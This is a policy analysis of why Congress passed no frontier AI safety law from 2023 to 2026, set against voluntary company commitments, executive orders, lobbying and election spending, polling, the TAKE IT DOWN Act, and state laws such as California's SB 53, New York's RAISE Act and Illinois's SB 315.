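On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They promised to have employees and outsiders test new models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks, and help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, the day Smith testified, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House (2024).

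In May, Altman had asked for testing before release, and now OpenAI had promised it. But the companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises. The testing promise applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover GPT-4.

Biden does not seem to have intended the commitments as a substitute for a law. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on much the same issues came into force, and a summary on Longterm Wiki describes them as interim measures. Three months later Biden made some of the promises compulsory, which is better evidence, because an administration can call a measure temporary and still be content if it lasts.

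On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies. Its main rule for companies required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. He did not use it to stop companies from releasing models that did badly in the tests. A licensing system would have needed an act of Congress.

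Later bills built on the order in at least two ways. S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 use its threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department also set up an institute to test models. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI, and several of the 2026 proposals would give it new powers.

It is harder to tell whether Biden's order also relieved the pressure for a law. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If the order had been holding back demand for legislation, demand should have grown after that. But the Senate's main AI fight over the following months was about stopping states from regulating. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill came only in September and attracted little support at first. This counts against the idea that the order was the obstacle to a law, but the election that returned Trump to office also gave Republicans the Senate, so the effects of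 the two changes are hard to separate.

Trump asked Congress for a different law from the one the executives had described. In March 2026 the White House published a framework of policies it considered "minimally burdensome" to AI companies, which it wanted in a federal standard that would override state rules (Hayden, 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*). After that, the White House could not easily argue that Congress had no need to act, but it disagreed with safety advocates about the law's purpose.

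### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made commitments to Biden in 2023, did not sign.

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described an agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the terms included protections against unintended access to systems, the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face break-in. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The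 Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* described the obligation as moral, so companies face no fine for breaking it.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

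- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors had no deadline to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, then go through all of 2027 without a completed audit. The standards due in January were also the companies' own. H.R. 9925, by contrast, would require annual audits for large developers.

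The accord came too late to have caused the failure in September. Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before its recess, and the Senate talks had stalled by the day of the signing. The accord may have mattered more in the lame-duck session, when any Republican who preferred to wait could point out that the companies were about to hire auditors. It did not stop members from writing bills, as Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all appeared after the signing.

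The accord might still lead to a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If a company misses a deadline in early 2027, the administration's response will show how serious it is about doing so.

Trump's own views probably mattered more than his accord. He had dismissed the danger as a hoax and could have vetoed any bill, and Johnson largely deferred to him. That gave Republican leaders good reason to hold back in 2026, but it can't explain why no such law passed in 2023 and 2024, when Biden was asking Congress to legislate.

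### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby Congress have to report what they spend on it. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta, which opposed SB 1047, reported about $19 million, $24 million and $26 million, though its lobbyists also worked on privacy, child safety and many other issues.

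In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about as much on lobbying as Meta did in ten days. The two AI companies' lobbying is therefore an unlikely reason for the failure of the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley hoped to turn into a bill that year. Meta had the money for a lobbying campaign, but its lobbying total doesn't show how much it spent on AI.

The reports also list the subjects that lobbyists raised, but not what they wanted. Anthropic's lobbyists might have asked for mandatory tests and OpenAI's for relief from state laws, and both would count as lobbying on AI.

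### The AI money in the 2026 elections

Election spending shows more about each side's aims. Most of it came from super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

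Two rival networks supplied the money. One of them, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described a campaign to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

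Public First wanted stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of that money was spent on elections. Some of the $79 million therefore went towards supporting stricter regulation.

The networks' biggest fight was in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge put the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

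The networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races also lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

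A super PAC can make its record look better by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network. A newsletter credited Fairshake with backing the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%, but it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto or AI super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive general election races with a result. Crypto groups supplied most of that money, so the result is weaker evidence about AI.

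Money can influence Congress without winning elections. Sledge described the strategy that Fairshake pioneered as building a huge fund, attacking a few opponents and rewarding allies in both parties. A representative who sees a rival network spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in any election filing.

The dates limit how much this fear can explain. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, more than two years after Altman's first testimony and a month after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze on state AI laws. The network's money may have discouraged some lawmakers in 2026, but spending totals alone don't show that it did. Researchers would need evidence that members changed their votes, amended their bills or withdrew their support because of it.

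### Public support and votes

Most Americans wanted AI rules well before the 2026 election. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, 80% said the government should prioritize keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, published in April 2025, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

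Neither question described a particular law. Gallup asked about AI safety and data security together, so someone who cared only about their medical records would have counted towards the 80%. A person can also want rules for AI but oppose a new federal agency, or support an agency but not licensing.

Support for a policy also matters less to a politician than the number of votes it might move. Suppose 80% of a state's 3 million voters, or 2.4 million people, support an AI policy. If only one in a hundred of those supporters would change their vote over AI, a senator who ignored the subject would risk 24,000 votes, and might lose more by neglecting prices or health care. When Gallup asked people in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, very few named AI.

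AI mattered much more in voters' decisions by November 2026, although many were voting about data centres rather than AI models. Stan reported that voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped to shape important races. The exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cited also did not clearly separate concern about data centres from concern about AI models. Building a data centre elsewhere might satisfy a voter who objects to it, but would not make the model it runs safer.

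Weak electoral pressure is therefore a plausible reason for inaction up to 2025. It is a less plausible reason for inaction in 2026, but the members who faced that year's voters had only a few weeks left in the session after the election, so the effect on Congress would not be visible until 2027.

### The deepfake law

Congress did pass one law on harm from AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't.

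Cruz and Klobuchar, whose talks on frontier models stalled in September 2026, sponsored the Take It Down Act. It passed the Senate by unanimous consent, the shortcut that failed for Hawley and Warner, and the House by 409–2. Melania Trump, the president's wife, campaigned for it, and Meta and Google supported it. Digital rights groups warned that platforms rushing to comply would also remove lawful images, but the groups had few allies in Congress.

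Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them told lawmakers what had happened. The law dealt with a specific act, and platforms already had staff who removed forbidden images. Lawmakers also did not have to create a new agency or decide what would happen to state laws. Most states already banned sharing real intimate images without consent.

### Three states regulate frontier models

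California, New York and Illinois passed laws much closer to what the executives had requested. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) described the laws as apparently coordinated, with each state adding to the others' work.

| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers | How it became law |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and risk assessments; report serious incidents; protect staff who report dangers | Signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047 |
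| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, with a state office to oversee them | Signed on 19 December 2025 and amended in March 2026 at the governor's request |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent third party audit their safety practices | Signed on 6 July 2026 |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It aims to prevent catastrophes that seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and it covers models that escape their developer's control, as The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* explained. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. The law's effect will depend on how strictly California applies it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argued that the state's choices would also matter to governments elsewhere.

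According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators amended it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found only minor substantive differences between the two laws.

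Illinois then added the audits that California's legislators had removed from SB 53. No other American jurisdiction required them.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI, compared the three laws. AEI usually favours free markets, but the report called compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. A law that critics of regulation can accept should be easier to pass than a licensing requirement.

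### Why these laws passed

States passed AI laws far more often than Congress did. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states by July 2026 and 150 enacted, a success rate of 12.5%. In recent Congresses, roughly 2% of all bills became law. Most state legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does, whatever the subject, so only part of the gap is specific to AI. Most of the 150 laws did not concern frontier models.

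Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states with frontier laws, and a minority there could not block a bill the way 41 US senators can. These advantages helped, but they were not enough in California in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was too broad and did not reflect the actual risks, according to CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress from January 2025 and did not pass a frontier law either.

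AI bills can win support from both parties. Fortune (2026) reported that an Illinois AI bill by the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, apparently SB 315, won nearly unanimous support despite a threat from Trump. A bill with that much support in the US Senate could have overcome a filibuster. The 60-vote rule matters for bills that divide the parties, so it can't fully explain why AI bills divided them in Congress.

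An identifiable victim probably helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass, but the three state laws passed without one. Parents who had lost children campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act, but it stalled in the House after passing the Senate 91–3 in 2024. It would have given platforms a broad duty of care towards children, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act required them to remove a particular picture within two days.

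Lighter demands are the best-supported explanation for why the state laws passed, because three states tried a heavier version first. In California, the same legislator wrote two bills. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, which required audits and the ability to shut a model down, and signed the second, which mainly required disclosure. New York's governor would not sign the RAISE Act until legislators had narrowed it. Connecticut failed twice to pass broad AI bills, then passed a narrower one that covered frontier developers, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. None of these states adopted a licensing requirement like the one Altman endorsed in 2023.

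Company money may have contributed to this. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the later state bills dropped SB 1047's controversial provisions on developers' liability, which the industry had fought. But the companies could also lobby in Sacramento and Albany, and both states still passed laws. Their influence therefore explains weak laws better than it explains the lack of any law. The idea that voters didn't care has a similar problem, because polls showed low public interest in AI in 2025, yet California and New York passed laws that year.

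Even federal bills with lighter requirements failed, including S. 3312, which relied on self-certification. By 2026, most large developers already had to follow California's SB 53, so a federal law that copied it would have added little to their obligations. CSIS saw signs of a consensus forming around published safety plans, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, while the federal government was actively opposing such state laws.

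That opposition points to something all four successful laws had in common, which is that nobody had to give up a state law to pass them. New York could copy California's law without deciding whether that law should survive, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act added a federal crime to existing state ones. After 2024, Congress could hardly discuss a frontier bill without also deciding whether to override the states. S. 3312 doesn't fit this explanation, because it failed before the dispute over preemption had become so bitter. Neither chamber voted on a bill with SB 53's duties and no preemption, which would have been a good test of how much the dispute mattered.
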